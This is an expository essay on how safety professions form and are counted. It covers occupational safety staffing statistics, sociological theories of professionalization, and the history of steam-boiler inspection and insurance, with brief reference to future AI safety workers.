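# How a safety profession forms around a new technology risk

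## What is a safety profession, and how is its size counted?

A safety profession is an occupation whose main task is to prevent or limit harm from a technology or an activity, and whose members share a body of knowledge and have some control over who does the work. Industrial hygienists, who measure and control the dusts, fumes and noise that make workers ill, are one example. Other safety occupations grew up around steam boilers, factory machinery, pollution and personal data, as some people made preventing a particular harm their full-time work. Training courses, associations and legal duties followed in only some of these fields.

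Artificial intelligence now has safety workers too. Older fields can offer clues about how many there will be, but those clues depend heavily on who counts as a safety worker.

### From a task to a profession

In a factory with a stamping press, someone has to check each morning that the guard over the press is in place. That check is a task, and anybody can do it, including the press operator, the foreman or the owner. If the factory gives one person the check along with accident investigations, training and record-keeping, it has created a job. The *Resolution Concerning Updating the International Standard Classification of Occupations* (2007), from the United Nations' labour agency, the ILO, defines a job as the tasks and duties of one person, and an occupation as a set of jobs whose main tasks are very similar. The safety officers of ten thousand factories therefore make up an occupation,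 even if they have never met and all learned the work by doing it.

People who do similar work do not necessarily form a profession. *Beyond Safety Training* (Bieder, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) says the English word implies that newcomers need some form of authorisation, that members have a monopoly over certain activities, and that professional bodies police their members' integrity and lobby for their status. The French *professionnel* is closer to a trade, with rules that practitioners work out among themselves and hand down. The group noticed the difference when it could not translate its project's title.

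The American factory safety officer does not meet the strict English standard. When the Institute of Medicine published *Occupational Safety and Health Professionals* in 2000, no US state required safety professionals to hold a licence, and many people with serious safety duties had no formal training. The occupation did have a large society, degree courses and its own examining board, founded in 1969. The definition above therefore requires only "some control" over who does the work. The sociologist Andrew Abbott calls an occupation's recognised claim to a kind of work its jurisdiction, and safety officers have only partial jurisdiction.

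Official statistics do not settle who belongs to a profession. The ILO uses "professionals" for a broad skill group that includes dentists, accountants, software developers and actors as well as occupational hygienists.

The safety workforce is wider than any of these. It consists of everyone paid to do safety work, whether or not they belong to a profession. The press operator who checks the guard does not have a safety occupation, but he is part of the safety workforce if he spends enough of his paid time on safety. Much of the disagreement over numbers starts with how much time is enough.

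Credentials are one way to decide who belongs to a safety profession. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certifications and licenses*, a certification comes from a non-governmental body and shows skill or knowledge, while a licence comes from a government agency and gives its holder legal authority to do the work. Certification usually involves a written, oral or practical examination, according to the Bureau's *Adding questions on certifications and licenses to the Current Population Survey*. Around 2000, the preferred route to the American title of Certified Safety Professional was an accredited safety degree, two examinations, and four years in a full-time post with at least half the work on safety. Holders typically earned 15 to 20 percent more than their uncertified colleagues, so employers evidently valued the title even though no licensing law required it.

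A staffing mandate legally requires an organisation to appoint someone to a safety role, but it may require little of the person appointed. Germany has had such a mandate for decades. It has produced a very large group of appointees (see the numbers below), but they are not generally considered a profession.

### Who does the work, and who pays for it

The factory's safety officer is a practitioner, someone who works on safety inside a firm that makes or uses the technology. Consultants and insurance staff do similar work from outside under contract. The officer depends on researchers, who establish what is dangerous and how to measure it. By 1917, for example, researchers at Harvard were studying how to measure hazardous concentrations of carbon monoxide in air. The officer also answers to outside inspectors and auditors, who check whether the firm has found and controlled its hazards.

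Different parties pay for safety practitioners, researchers, inspectors and auditors, so one group can grow while another does not. Employers pay practitioners. Government laboratories, universities, companies and bodies linked to trade unions pay for research. The state pays its inspectors, while an insurer or the audited firm may pay a private auditor.

In American factories, government inspectors appeared decades before in-house safety staff. Massachusetts began using factory inspectors in 1867. According to the Institute of Medicine, in-house safety staff appeared only in the early 1900s, after New Jersey, Wisconsin and other states had passed workers' compensation laws that made employers pay for accidents. Even then, mainly the larger steel and insurance companies had a dedicated safety person. Other firms gave the job to an experienced employee who knew the plant. Someone counting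 American factory safety staff in 1890 would have found few people other than inspectors, and could easily have concluded that safety was a small branch of government.

The boundaries between these groups are unclear in practice. Researchers are the hardest to count because many of them do not think of themselves as working in safety. An aerosol scientist may work in an engineering department and have no safety training, yet produce results that industrial hygienists rely on.

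### Five ways of counting

The quickest method is to count the jobs under a given title. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Health and Safety Specialists and Technicians* lists 163,700 US jobs in 2024. About a fifth of them are technicians, who typically need only a high school diploma. The category includes both government inspectors and company staff, but it leaves out related titles. The bureau's *Health and Safety Engineers* lists another 23,800 jobs. Data USA's *Occupational health and safety specialists and technicians* reports a workforce of only 97,300, plus or minus about 7,700, for the same title and year as the bureau's first count. The bureau counts jobs and Data USA counts people, which may explain some of the gap of about 66,000 but is unlikely to explain all of it.

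Counting by job function means asking what people do, whatever their title. The most careful American attempt is *National Assessment of the Occupational Safety and Health Workforce* (McAdams, Kerwin and colleagues, 2011), a survey of employers for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal research institute for the field. It estimated that there were 48,660 professionals in December 2010, of whom 28,722 worked mainly in occupational safety and most of the rest in industrial hygiene, nursing, medicine and smaller specialities. The range of uncertainty for the total was about 37,000 to 60,000. The survey counted only direct employees who had at least a bachelor's degree in the field or a related one and spent a significant part of their working time on it. The sample also left out most workplaces with fewer than 100 employees and covered industries with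 about three quarters of the country's safety specialists. McAdams and colleagues acknowledged that the total was an underestimate.

How many people the NIOSH figure left out depends on the threshold for counting someone as part of the profession. The trade magazine ISHN found in its own 2011 survey that a quarter of respondents did safety work part-time and that 60 percent had no degree in a related subject. In small businesses, the owner, plant manager or head of personnel often does the safety work. Markiewicz goes furthest, arguing in *Can't get a handle on the OSH workforce* that each of roughly 8 million US worksites should have somebody with safety responsibility. This is more a proposal than a measurement, but counting one person per worksite would give a total more than 160 times the NIOSH figure, for the same country in about the same years.

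Researchers often fall back on membership lists because they are easy to obtain. The Institute of Medicine started with the 76,000 active members of the societies for safety, hygiene, occupational medicine and occupational nursing, learned that as many as 50,000 more people might be eligible, and estimated that there were 75,000 to 125,000 professionals. It warned that this method misses practitioners who never join a society and double-counts those who join two. The largest society, the American Society of Safety Engineers, had about 33,000 members, more than the total number of occupational safety professionals in the later NIOSH survey. The two figures are consistent only if many members lacked the degree or worked in places the survey did not reach.

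Membership data also go out of date. The State of New Jersey's *Occupational Safety and Health Professionals* uses the society's membership as its official indicator, and its table lists the same national figure, 29,980, for four consecutive years and then a figure almost 3,000 higher. Annual growth calculated from that table would be zero for three years and then rise sharply.

Certificate holders are a smaller and more clearly defined group, because each has been examined. About 10,000 people were Certified Safety Professionals in 1998. Estimating a whole workforce from such a figure requires a different multiplier for each field, because the certified share varies. In the survey by McAdams and colleagues, 28 percent of safety professionals held an active certification in their own discipline, compared with 66 percent of industrial hygienists. There were therefore between three and four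 safety professionals for each certified one, and about one and a half hygienists for each certified hygienist.

The last method is to count the posts that a law requires, and it can give by far the largest numbers. German employers above a certain size must appoint *Sicherheitsbeauftragte*, safety representatives who watch for hazards among their colleagues alongside their ordinary jobs. Haufe's *Setzen Sie Ihre Sicherheitsbeauftragten optimal ein*, a specialist publisher's guide, puts their number at about 670,000 in 2017, compared with about 74,000 trained safety specialists and fewer than 11,500 company doctors. A table from the DGUV, the umbrella body of the statutory accident insurers, lists 744,635 representatives. It also lists 1,653 safety specialists, but that figure counts people who completed the training, not people working in the job. Treating it as the number at work would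 understate the occupation by a factor of about 45.

A change in the law can also remove posts that the law created. In March 2026 the Bundestag, the German parliament, voted to raise the general threshold for the duty to appoint safety representatives from 20 employees to 50. The government expects this to remove the need for about 123,000 representatives, around one in six, according to Junge Welt's newspaper report *Bundestag senkt Zahl der Sicherheitsbeauftragten* (2026). The number of posts doesn't show how much safety work would be lost. *Deregulierung & Sicherheitsbeauftragte* (2025), from the safety professionals' association VDSI, opposes the cut but describes the posts as honorary. *Reform der Sicherheitsbeauftragten* (2026), from the employers' federation BDA, cites the labour ministry's expected saving of €135 million. If that is an annual figure, as Junge Welt reports, the saving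 is about €1,100 per post a year, which would pay for a few days of one person's work.

### Heads, hours and ratios

Counts of a profession usually convert part-time posts to full-time equivalents (FTEs), so that two people working half time count as one. The conversion requires data on how people spend their week and a decision about which work counts as safety. In a 1997 survey, members of the American Society of Safety Engineers reported spending 59 percent of their time on safety proper. If all 33,000 members worked full time and divided their time as the respondents did, they supplied about 19,500 FTEs of safety work. Including the hours they spent on health, hygiene and the environment raises the total to about 29,000.

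A staffing ratio divides the number of safety staff by the number of employees, hospital beds, reactors or other units they protect. Ratios make countries and industries of different sizes comparable, but only if they count the same kind of staff. New Jersey's indicator gives 22.5 safety professionals per 100,000 employed Americans in 2010. Germany's commercial sector had one safety representative for every 80 employees in 2017, or 1,250 per 100,000. The German figure is more than 50 times higher, but it counts employees such as machinists and clerks who have safety duties on top of their regular jobs, whereas the American figure counts fee-paying members of a professional society.

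An invented pump manufacturer with 1,600 employees shows how one workplace can produce all these numbers. Three employees have the title of safety officer and work full time on safety. Their boss also works full time on safety but has the title of operations manager. An engineer spends half her time designing machine guards, and six production supervisors each spend a quarter of the week on safety checks. The law requires one safety representative per 80 employees, so 20 machinists and clerks hold that post, each spending two hours of a 40-hour week on it.

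| Way of counting | Who falls inside | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate holders | The manager and one officer | 2 |
| Job titles | The three officers | 3 |
| Association members | The manager, two officers and the engineer | 4 |
| Job functions, half the week or more | The officers, the manager and the engineer | 5 |
| Posts required by law | The representatives | 20 |
| Job functions, any regular safety duty | All of these and the six supervisors | 31 |

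The highest count is more than 15 times the lowest, though all the counts are correct. The firm has 7 full-time equivalents: 3 from the officers, 1 from the manager, 0.5 from engineering, 1.5 from the supervisors and 1 from all the representatives combined. None of these figures includes the state inspector who visits each spring or the university laboratory that tested the guards, because the firm does not employ them.

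If parliament then abolishes the representatives and the firm lets their posts lapse, the widest headcount falls by almost two thirds, from 31 to 11. The hours of safety work fall by a seventh, and the number of certificate holders does not change.

Forecasts of a profession's size also depend on who is counted. A prediction that the pump maker's safety staff will double could mean two more certificate holders or 31 more people with some safety duty, which would have different implications for budgets, training places and the firm itself. Likewise, a forecast of millions of AI safety workers by 2040 is meaningless unless the forecaster says who counts as one.

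## How do sociologists explain the rise of a new profession?

American safety officers formed a profession of sorts without a licensing law, while Germany's safety representatives have not formed one despite having a law to support them. Sociologists offer four main explanations of why some occupations become professions and others do not. Harold Wilensky described a sequence of steps that occupations tend to follow. Magali Sarfatti Larson saw professions as organised attempts to control a market. Andrew Abbott studied how occupations compete for tasks. Lauren Edelman and Frank Dobbin traced many specialist jobs to vague laws, which employers hired people to interpret. These explanations differ on what starts the process and who drives it, so they lead to different forecasts for a new safety field.

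### A sequence of steps

In the early 1960s, many people thought that occupations of every kind were turning into professions. Wilensky (1964), in *The Professionalization of Everyone?*, checked this idea against the histories of eighteen occupations. They ranged from established professions such as medicine and law, through nursing, librarianship and social work, to newer ones such as city planning and hospital administration. Two of the eighteen, advertising and funeral direction, were doubtful candidates.

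A profession typically forms in five steps. People start doing the work full time. They want better-trained recruits, so a school opens. Its teachers and graduates form an association, which tries to settle what the job includes and who is fit to do it. The association campaigns for a licensing law, and finally it adopts a formal code of ethics. Each step helps cause the next. For instance, graduates resent competing with untrained people, and an association lets them lobby a legislature.

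Five events can happen in 120 different orders, so chance is a poor explanation for professions sharing the same sequence. But some of the order is nearly inevitable. Few people would open a school for a job that nobody does yet, and a legislature can hardly license a job before someone has defined the qualification. The more informative questions are whether schools usually come before associations and whether codes of ethics usually come after licences.

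Newer and marginal occupations often departed from the sequence. Wilensky attributed this to the power struggles and status-seeking found in all occupations. For example, an occupation that wants recognition quickly may write its code of ethics first, because a committee can do this without waiting for a legislature to pass a licensing law.

Abbott, who published an empirical analysis of the order of professionalization in 1991, objected to the idea of a uniform process. *Does bibliometric research confer legitimacy to research assessment practice?*, a study of research evaluators that uses Abbott's theory, summarises his objection that such models could not account for how differently professions had developed. The order is also hard to test, because a historian has to decide whether a school that soon closed counts as the first one, and whether a city society counts as an association or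 only a national body does. Different choices can reverse the order of two steps.

Wilensky claimed only that the process was typical, so variety alone does not refute him. He also expected most occupations to stop partway, and his main conclusion was that very few would ever have the authority of medicine or law. Muzio, Aulakh and Kirkpatrick, in *Professional Occupations and Organizations*, report that professional and technical occupations rose from 12 percent of the US workforce in 1965 to 21 percent in 2016. This growth does not contradict Wilensky's conclusion, because most of these workers have far less control than doctors do over who may do their work.

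Wilensky thought that an occupation's knowledge largely determined how far it could go. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Wilensky (1980) called this the article's most original theme and regretted that readers had mostly overlooked it. The best basis for a profession is knowledge that lies between the general and the narrow, and combines book learning with judgement acquired under supervision. If the knowledge is too general, everyone has it and nobody needs a specialist, while knowledge that is too narrow is easy to turn into a routine. In a factory, "be careful near the press" is too general and "check that the guard is bolted on" is too narrow, but working out why a guarded press keeps injuring people may be about right.

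Wilensky also surveyed 490 professors, lawyers and engineers. The results suggested that working in a bureaucracy may weaken the ideal of service more than it threatens autonomy. The survey covered no safety occupation, but if the finding holds for safety staff, a salaried safety officer could remain free to make technical judgments while becoming less willing to put the public before the employer.

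If a new safety field follows the sequence, full-time jobs will come well before credentials, and counting only certificate holders will miss most of the early workforce. American safety officers fit this part of the account, since companies employed them decades before the occupation had an examining board.

### A project to control a market

Larson became interested in the subject through a failed union drive. In the early 1970s she followed a group of architects who told organisers that joining a union would be "unprofessional", even though their employers could lay them off overnight. She wanted to know what was so special about being a professional. Earlier writers had mostly said that professionals knew more, served important needs and put clients first, but had not explained how they came to be that way.

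Larson argued in *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977) that professions arose because practitioners organised to create them. She restates and corrects the argument in *Professions Today* (2018). In nineteenth-century England and America, practitioners faced unregulated competition, and buyers had trouble telling well-trained practitioners from quacks. Reformers responded by standardising training so that everyone who completed it offered a recognisable service. Larson calls this the production of producers. But recruits had no reason to accept long training if untrained rivals could still undercut them. The reformers therefore needed a sheltered market, which meant persuading the public and the state that their service was better than the competition. Those who succeeded turned scarce knowledge into income and status. The entry *Professionals and Professionalization* on Encyclopedia.com describes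 the aim as collective mobility, in which the whole occupation rises together, often because its members do not want to fall behind a neighbouring one.

Larson's best evidence is a comparison of medicine with engineering. In the nineteenth century, engineers arguably had the stronger scientific claim, and demand for their work far exceeded supply. Doctors were still fighting homeopaths for patients, and the side that eventually won did not do so by showing that it knew more. Yet medicine became a much stronger profession than engineering. Its clients were individuals with no organisation of their own, its practitioners shared a base in the hospital, and everybody cared about the results. Engineers mostly worked for large, powerful employers, who had little reason to let an association decide whom they could hire.

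Safety officers, like engineers, are paid by their employer, while the people they protect are usually workers or members of the public who neither pay for the service nor choose who provides it. Larson's account therefore predicts that safety officers will have only weak protection from competition. They will have voluntary certificates that bring some extra pay, but no power to exclude people without them. The American title of Certified Safety Professional fits this prediction well. Where practitioners win a licence, the account predicts a smaller workforce than an open market would produce, because long training keeps people out.

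Larson criticizes her own book for being too abstract, making too sharp a break between pre-industrial and modern professions, and ignoring the fact that the classic professions were mostly male and white. In Germany, for example, primary school teachers who tried to raise their status through training found that their gender held them back. She also thinks it was a serious mistake to treat each profession as a single actor from the start. She concluded from Elizabeth Popp Berman's study of English medicine before the reform of 1858 that someone first had to create a united profession, which was hard work. The same may be true of a new safety field, where the engineers, lawyers and researchers may not think of themselves as colleagues.

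The book covers only England and America, which matters most when comparing countries. In *Similarities in Contexts and Theorizing*, Evetts contrasts the guild-like, market-based professions of the English-speaking world with those of continental Europe, where associations worked closely with government and the state often regulated training and examinations. A strong state could even give an occupation privileges before the occupation had shown any technical superiority, as the historian Matthew Ramsey found for medical monopolies. The book also leaves out employers. Muzio and Kirkpatrick (2011) write in *Professions and organizations* that sociologists traditionally concentrated on the strategies of professions, although organisations have in some cases become important in shaping professional identities and regulation.

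Larson accepts the point about Europe but defends the core of her argument, that expert occupations everywhere still try to tie certified training to good positions, though in different ways. She also thinks the book did not neglect salaried experts, because it gave an important place to what she calls techno-bureaucratic professions, such as social workers, planners and hospital specialists, which grew up inside the organisations that employed them. Those fields are a closer model for safety staff than medicine is. They also show the limits of the market argument, because a hospital can create a specialism for its own purposes without anyone having campaigned for it.

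### Competition for tasks

In *The System of Professions* (1988), Abbott studied professions together, whereas most earlier studies took one at a time. Using cases from nineteenth- and twentieth-century England, France and America, he argued that an occupation's history depends on the occupations around it, because a group that claims a task often takes it from another. A new technology may create tasks that nobody yet controls, or an occupation may abandon work it used to do. Several groups then compete for jurisdiction over the work.

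Professions base their claims on three things that experts do with a problem: diagnosis, inference and treatment. For example, an industrial hygienist visits a workshop where several people feel dizzy. She diagnoses the problem as solvent exposure rather than heat, and her treatment is to recommend a different solvent or better ventilation. Inference is the reasoning she needs when the diagnosis does not point to an obvious treatment. She has to work out how the vapour moves through the room, who breathes it and which change would reduce it most. *Integrating care for neurodevelopmental disorders by unpacking control*, a health-care study, uses the example of a bridge engineer, who cannot simply hand over the blueprint of the last bridge she repaired. Outsiders find inference hard to follow, which makes it valuable to a profession but also exposes the profession to attack from rivals who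 say they can do the job as well. If the reasoning becomes pure routine, there is no longer a case for using a professional.

Abbott gives abstract knowledge the deciding role. In a passage quoted in the blog post *The professions as an object of study*, he points out that beauticians have licences and estate agents have codes of ethics. Members of an occupation with abstract knowledge can go further by redefining problems and claiming new ones, as doctors did with alcoholism, hyperactivity in children and obesity. A safety occupation whose members know only about boilers will shrink as boilers become safe or rare, but one with a general theory of accidents can move on to cranes and chemical plants.

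Competitors make their claims in the law, in public opinion and in the workplace, but only a few win full control. *Nurse prescribing of medicines in Western European and Anglo-Saxon countries* (Kroezen, van Dijk and colleagues, 2011) lists five lesser outcomes, which Abbott calls settlements. The table applies them to the fictional pump manufacturer, which has started using a coating that gives off toxic fumes.

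| Outcome | What it means | At the pump manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Full jurisdiction | One occupation controls the task | Only hygienists may assess and control the fumes |
| Subordination | One occupation directs others, who do part of the work | Technicians take air samples under a hygienist's orders |
| Intellectual jurisdiction | One occupation controls the knowledge but lets others practise | Hygienists set the method and engineers apply it |
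| Division of labour | Two occupations have separate parts of equal standing | Hygienists measure the air and engineers design the ventilation |
| Advisory jurisdiction | One occupation may interpret or partly modify what another does | Engineers decide, and a hygienist may suggest changes |
| Client differentiation | Parts of a profession serve different clients | Staff hygienists serve large factories and consultants serve small workshops |

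The fumes are equally dangerous in every row, but the number of hygienists the factory needs varies. Full jurisdiction might require a whole team, while one hygienist could advise several factories. A forecast of safety staff based only on the size of the hazard would miss this difference.

Kroezen and colleagues tested Abbott's scheme on a dispute over who may prescribe medicines, traditionally a task for doctors. They reviewed 124 publications and found that seven countries had introduced prescribing by nurses. Some countries let nurses prescribe independently, so nurses and doctors share full jurisdiction, an outcome Abbott considered very rare. In others, a doctor makes the initial diagnosis and the nurse then prescribes in consultation with the doctor, which the researchers class as a division of labour. Doctors kept most of the control in most countries. Nurses seemed to gain wider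 rights where the pressure for change came from a wish for efficiency, so who wins a jurisdictional contest may depend on what the people paying for the service want.

Critics find the theory hard to test. Schönfelder and Nilsen (2016), in *An ideal-typical model for comparing interprofessional relations and skill mix*, say that jurisdiction, as Abbott presents it, lacks measurable parameters for comparing health systems. If every outcome counts as a settlement, no outcome can contradict the theory. But Schönfelder and Nilsen think researchers can solve the problem by adding parameters, and they cite work on nurse prescribing as an example. Their own study scored 31 European health systems on six features, including nurses' education and independence. Such measures are needed because countries with similar staffing ratios can have very different settlements. Sweden and Germany have almost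 the same ratio of nurses to doctors, 2.9 and 3.0, but Swedish nurses have a high degree of autonomy, while German nurses work under medical authority.

Another criticism is that Abbott makes working life sound like constant conflict. *Muscling in and Making Space*, a 2025 study of surgical care for older people, accepts that occupations compete but looks at how they also reach collaborative settlements. Such settlements may be common in safety work, which often needs several kinds of knowledge at once.

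Abbott's account predicts that established occupations will claim much of the work in a new safety field before a new occupation can form. Engineers, lawyers and auditors already have employers, courses and legal standing. The safety workforce could then grow quickly without producing a separate profession, because much of the growth would be in other occupations.

### Vague laws and the specialists who interpret them

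Edelman and Dobbin start with the employer. Suppose a new law requires the pump manufacturer to take "reasonable steps" against a hazard but does not define them. Inspectors seldom visit and courts have not yet ruled, so the managers cannot tell what would satisfy a judge. They therefore hire a specialist, who asks what other firms do, writes a policy, starts a training course and sets up a complaints procedure. Each warning about lawsuits strengthens the case for her budget. Other firms copy the arrangements because they look responsible. When a case reaches court, the judge decides what is reasonable by looking at what respectable firms do. The specialists' practices thus become the standard, and a firm without a specialist looks negligent.

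Edelman (1990), in *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, used event-history analysis to study how American civil rights law affected personnel practices at 52 organisations. This method estimates how likely an organisation is to adopt a practice in a given period and what changes that likelihood. For example, if 50 firms have no grievance procedure in January and five adopt one by December, the adoption rate for the year is 10 percent. The researcher then tests whether such rates rise after a law passes. Edelman concluded that the civil rights mandates of the 1960s made arbitrary treatment of employees look illegitimate. Employers responded by expanding due process, meaning formal ways for employees to challenge decisions.

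Two of her later articles, which the podcast Talking About Organizations discusses in *Organizations and Law*, describe how employers at first responded to the law in many different ways. Some responses gained acceptance because they were visible signs of effort against discrimination, and other organisations then adopted them. In *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) argues that judges came to defer to these structures even when compliance was only symbolic, so a structure that satisfies a judge may do little to reduce harm.

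In a 1998 study, Frank Dobbin and John Sutton found that American employers set up specialist departments after federal laws of the early 1970s on discrimination, workplace safety and employee benefits. Over time, managers stopped describing the departments as a response to law and began to defend them as good business. If safety staff can also justify their work as good business, their jobs may survive a later weakening of the law.

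Germany's law on safety representatives is precise, so the number of posts depends directly on the threshold that parliament sets. A staffing mandate like this can create many posts quickly without giving anyone the power to decide what compliance means, whereas a vague law may create fewer posts at first but give the people in them more influence. Under either kind of law, the number of posts should grow soon after legislation, roughly in proportion to the number of organisations covered.

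Outsiders find it hard to see whether an employer has treated people fairly, so procedures can stand in for results. Many safety risks are similar because the harm is rare, delayed or hard to trace to one firm, and Edelman's account should work best for those. Civil rights law may be a poor guide to physical hazards such as boiler explosions, where failure is easier to see. A sample of 52 organisations is also small, and other things besides the law changed in the 1960s, though Dobbin and Sutton's study makes it less likely that the pattern was peculiar to civil rights.

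### Where the explanations conflict

The accounts conflict most sharply over timing. In Wilensky's sequence, practitioners already exist in some number when they ask for a law. In Edelman and Dobbin's account, the law comes first and creates the demand for practitioners. Comparing the dates of the first full-time posts and the first relevant law can often settle which account fits a case better. However, a law that regulates employers is different from a licensing law, and a field may get the former decades before it gets a licensing law, if it ever gets one.

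Larson and Abbott disagree about how far knowledge explains a profession's success. Larson argues that knowledge is never enough, and cites medicine's victory over homeopathy as proof. Abbott could reply that a profession's abstract knowledge doesn't have to be correct for the profession to win, but it must let members explain new problems in a way that the public and the state accept. This defence is reasonable, but if the winner's knowledge need not work better than the loser's, researchers have to identify "strong" knowledge without looking at who won.

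The accounts also differ on how large a new profession becomes. A successful market project limits entry, so numbers grow slowly and pay rises. A vague law pushes thousands of employers to hire at once, often before any qualification exists. Under Abbott's theory, the profession's size depends on how much of the work neighbouring occupations absorb. Wilensky's sequence implies little about numbers, except that they should start to grow before the credentials appear.

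| Account | Observations that would favour it | Observations that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Wilensky | Most fields acquire full-time jobs, schools, associations, licences and codes in that order | The order varies widely, even among fields that become established professions |
| Larson | Practitioners campaign to exclude the uncertified, and pay rises after they succeed | The state or employers impose a credential that practitioners never sought |
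| Abbott | Neighbouring occupations claim the work early, and the winner's theory extends to new hazards | An occupation with only routine knowledge keeps full control for decades despite capable rivals |
| Edelman and Dobbin | Hiring jumps after a vague law, and specialists' practices later turn up in court rulings or official guidance | Specialists are already common before any law, or hiring follows only precise rules |

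More than one account can be right about the same field. A law may create the first jobs, several occupations may compete for them, and the winners may then organise to keep others out. Each account would then explain a different period, so evidence from one period could not refute an account of another.

All four accounts leave out a simpler reason to hire safety staff: accidents cost money. The workers' compensation laws passed shortly before American companies began hiring in-house safety staff were not especially vague about who had to pay, and the first safety staff had no profession to campaign for them. If hiring rises and falls with the cost of accidents, that cost may predict the size of a safety workforce better than any of the four accounts.

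## How did boiler explosions and factory injuries produce safety engineers?

Steam boilers killed people in Britain for about fifty years before manufacturers organised to inspect them. American factories maimed workers for at least forty years before many owners hired safety engineers. The public knew of the danger throughout, so something besides the harm must have created the jobs. Possible causes include the cost of accidents, public disasters, advances in engineering and the law.

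### Fifty years of explosions

Eighteenth-century boilers rarely worked above 10 pounds per square inch and seldom exploded. After 1800 Richard Trevithick and others used pressures above 30 pounds, which made engines cheaper to run but put far more strain on the metal. *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* (Bartrip, 1980) describes untrained boiler-minders who put bricks on the safety valve to raise the pressure. One factory inspector knew of a 12-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers.

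| Decade | Recorded explosions in Britain | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–09 | 2 | 3 |
| 1820–29 | 13 | 28 |
| 1840–49 | 104 | 209 |
| 1850–59 | 248 | 486 |
| 1860–69 | 483 | 710 |

Better records and more boilers explain part of the rise, but Bartrip calculates that deaths grew faster than steam horsepower between about 1840 and 1869. However, Bottomley's *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70* finds that steam power spread more widely than historians had thought, so the risk per boiler may have grown less than Bartrip's comparison suggests.

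The owner of an exploded boiler seldom compensated the people it hurt. Coroners' juries almost always returned a verdict of accidental death, and an injured worker who sued had to show that the employer was personally negligent. In 1871 an engineer told a parliamentary committee that he knew of no lawsuit against a steam user under the Fatal Accidents Act, which Parliament had passed 25 years earlier.

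### The first federal inspectors

In the United States, the worst explosions happened on passenger steamboats. After the *Helen McGregor* blew up near Memphis in 1830 and killed about 60 people, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved a popular theory that water inside a boiler broke down into explosive hydrogen. The institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and few people on the rivers learned of it.

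In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. Less than three months later Congress passed *An Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, the first federal safety regulation. Judges appointed the inspectors, and boat owners paid each inspector $5 per inspection. The act did not define a sound boiler. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) reports that many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. The act also made an explosion evidence of negligence unless the owner could prove otherwise, but few victims sued, partly because many owners could not pay damages.

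In 1852 Congress amended the law to create a proper inspectorate. The act provided for nine supervising inspectors at $1,500 a year and two local inspectors in each of 25 districts, 59 posts in all. Local salaries ranged from $200 in Vermont to $2,000 in New York and New Orleans. Nine districts paid $400 or less, so many of these posts were probably part-time. Owners still paid a yearly fee of $20 to $35 per vessel, but it now went to the customs collector, and an inspector earned the same salary whatever he found.

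The inspectors tested each boiler every year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler leaks or splits during the test instead of exploding. The inspectors also licensed the engineers and pilots, so the people who ran the boilers had a legal credential before boiler inspection became a profession.

Langlois and colleagues compared the number of explosions with the distance people travelled on the western rivers from 1825 to 1860. They found no measurable effect of the 1838 act. After the 1852 act, explosions per mile were about 65 percent lower than their model would otherwise have predicted. The rate had already been falling for decades as builders improved pumps, gauges and boiler plates. The date of the extra fall is less certain, because the model also shows a significant but weaker effect if the change is assumed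 to come in 1854 or 1856.

The act covered passenger vessels only. A factory owner on the riverbank could still run any boiler he liked.

### Inspection by subscription

William Fairbairn, a Manchester engineer who built boilers and often gave evidence at inquests, proposed regular inspection in 1851. He was at first open to government involvement, but by 1853 he wanted manufacturers to run the scheme themselves. The Manchester association began work in January 1855 with 271 members, out of 635 firms and individuals invited. Members paid £2 to join and 30 shillings a year per boiler. Fairbairn said its main purpose was safety, but he also wanted to remove "any pretence for Government inspection".

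The association's inspectors could only advise, and the association paid nothing if a boiler exploded after inspection. Competitors soon offered both inspection and insurance. Robert Longridge, the association's chief inspector until 1858, became chief engineer of the first company formed to insure boilers, according to *Steam Boiler Assurance Co* on Grace's Guide. Boiler inspectors now had more than one possible employer. The association thought insurance would make owners careless, but it lost so much business that in 1864 it began to guarantee the boilers it approved. The guarantee was £300 per boiler, according to a biography of Fairbairn on Electric Scotland. By 1874 the association had 768 members, 2,689 boilers under inspection and an income of £5,236, or just under £2 per boiler.

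Most boiler owners never joined an inspection scheme. In 1870 private bodies inspected fewer than 20,000 of Britain's 100,000 to 200,000 boilers, and one witness suggested that their customers were mainly firms that already kept their boilers in good order. An insurer that found a dangerous boiler could only refuse to renew the policy. The chairman of one insurance company knew of rejected boilers that had stayed in use, sometimes with disastrous results.

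Private inspection also helped to prevent state inspection. When three members of Parliament introduced a bill for state inspection in 1869, boiler insurers lobbied against it and the sponsors withdrew it. A parliamentary committee, whose chairman also sat on the Manchester association's committee, then rejected compulsory inspection. The association later drafted a bill itself, as the Science Museum Group's *Manchester Steam Users Association* recounts. The resulting act of 1882 required official inquiries after explosions but did not make inspection compulsory.

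Deaths from boiler explosions had already fallen by then. They averaged 33 a year from 1881 to 1885, compared with 71 a year in the 1860s, although many more boilers were in use. Bartrip lists stronger steel, better riveting, private inspection, improved medical care and more careful management as possible reasons. The Victorian figures can't show how much each contributed, but modern studies can compare similar workplaces to estimate the effect of inspection.

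### Why an insurer pays for inspection

In 1857 a group of men in Hartford, Connecticut, formed the Polytechnic Club to discuss science in everyday life, and they often talked about boiler explosions. According to HSB, the company that grew out of the club, many Americans dismissed explosions as acts of God, and factory owners expected to lose a boiler and a worker or two. Club members thought that inspection could prevent most explosions and that insurance would give owners a reason to accept it. The company opened on this principle in 1866 as the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company.

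*Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, an actuarial paper, lists Hartford's first prices. The yearly premium was 1 to 1.5 percent of the sum insured. The paper's example is a plant with two boilers, insured for $4,000 including machinery and buildings. At a rate of 1.25 percent, its premium would be $50 a year.

The other numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the boilers are badly corroded and have a 1 in 100 chance each year of an explosion that destroys everything insured. The insurer's expected loss is $4,000 × 1/100, or $40 a year. An inspector who costs $15 a year finds the corrosion, the owner makes repairs, and the chance falls to 1 in 500.

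| Per year | Without inspection | With inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Premium | $50 | $50 |
| Expected loss | $40 | $8 |
| Cost of inspection | $0 | $15 |
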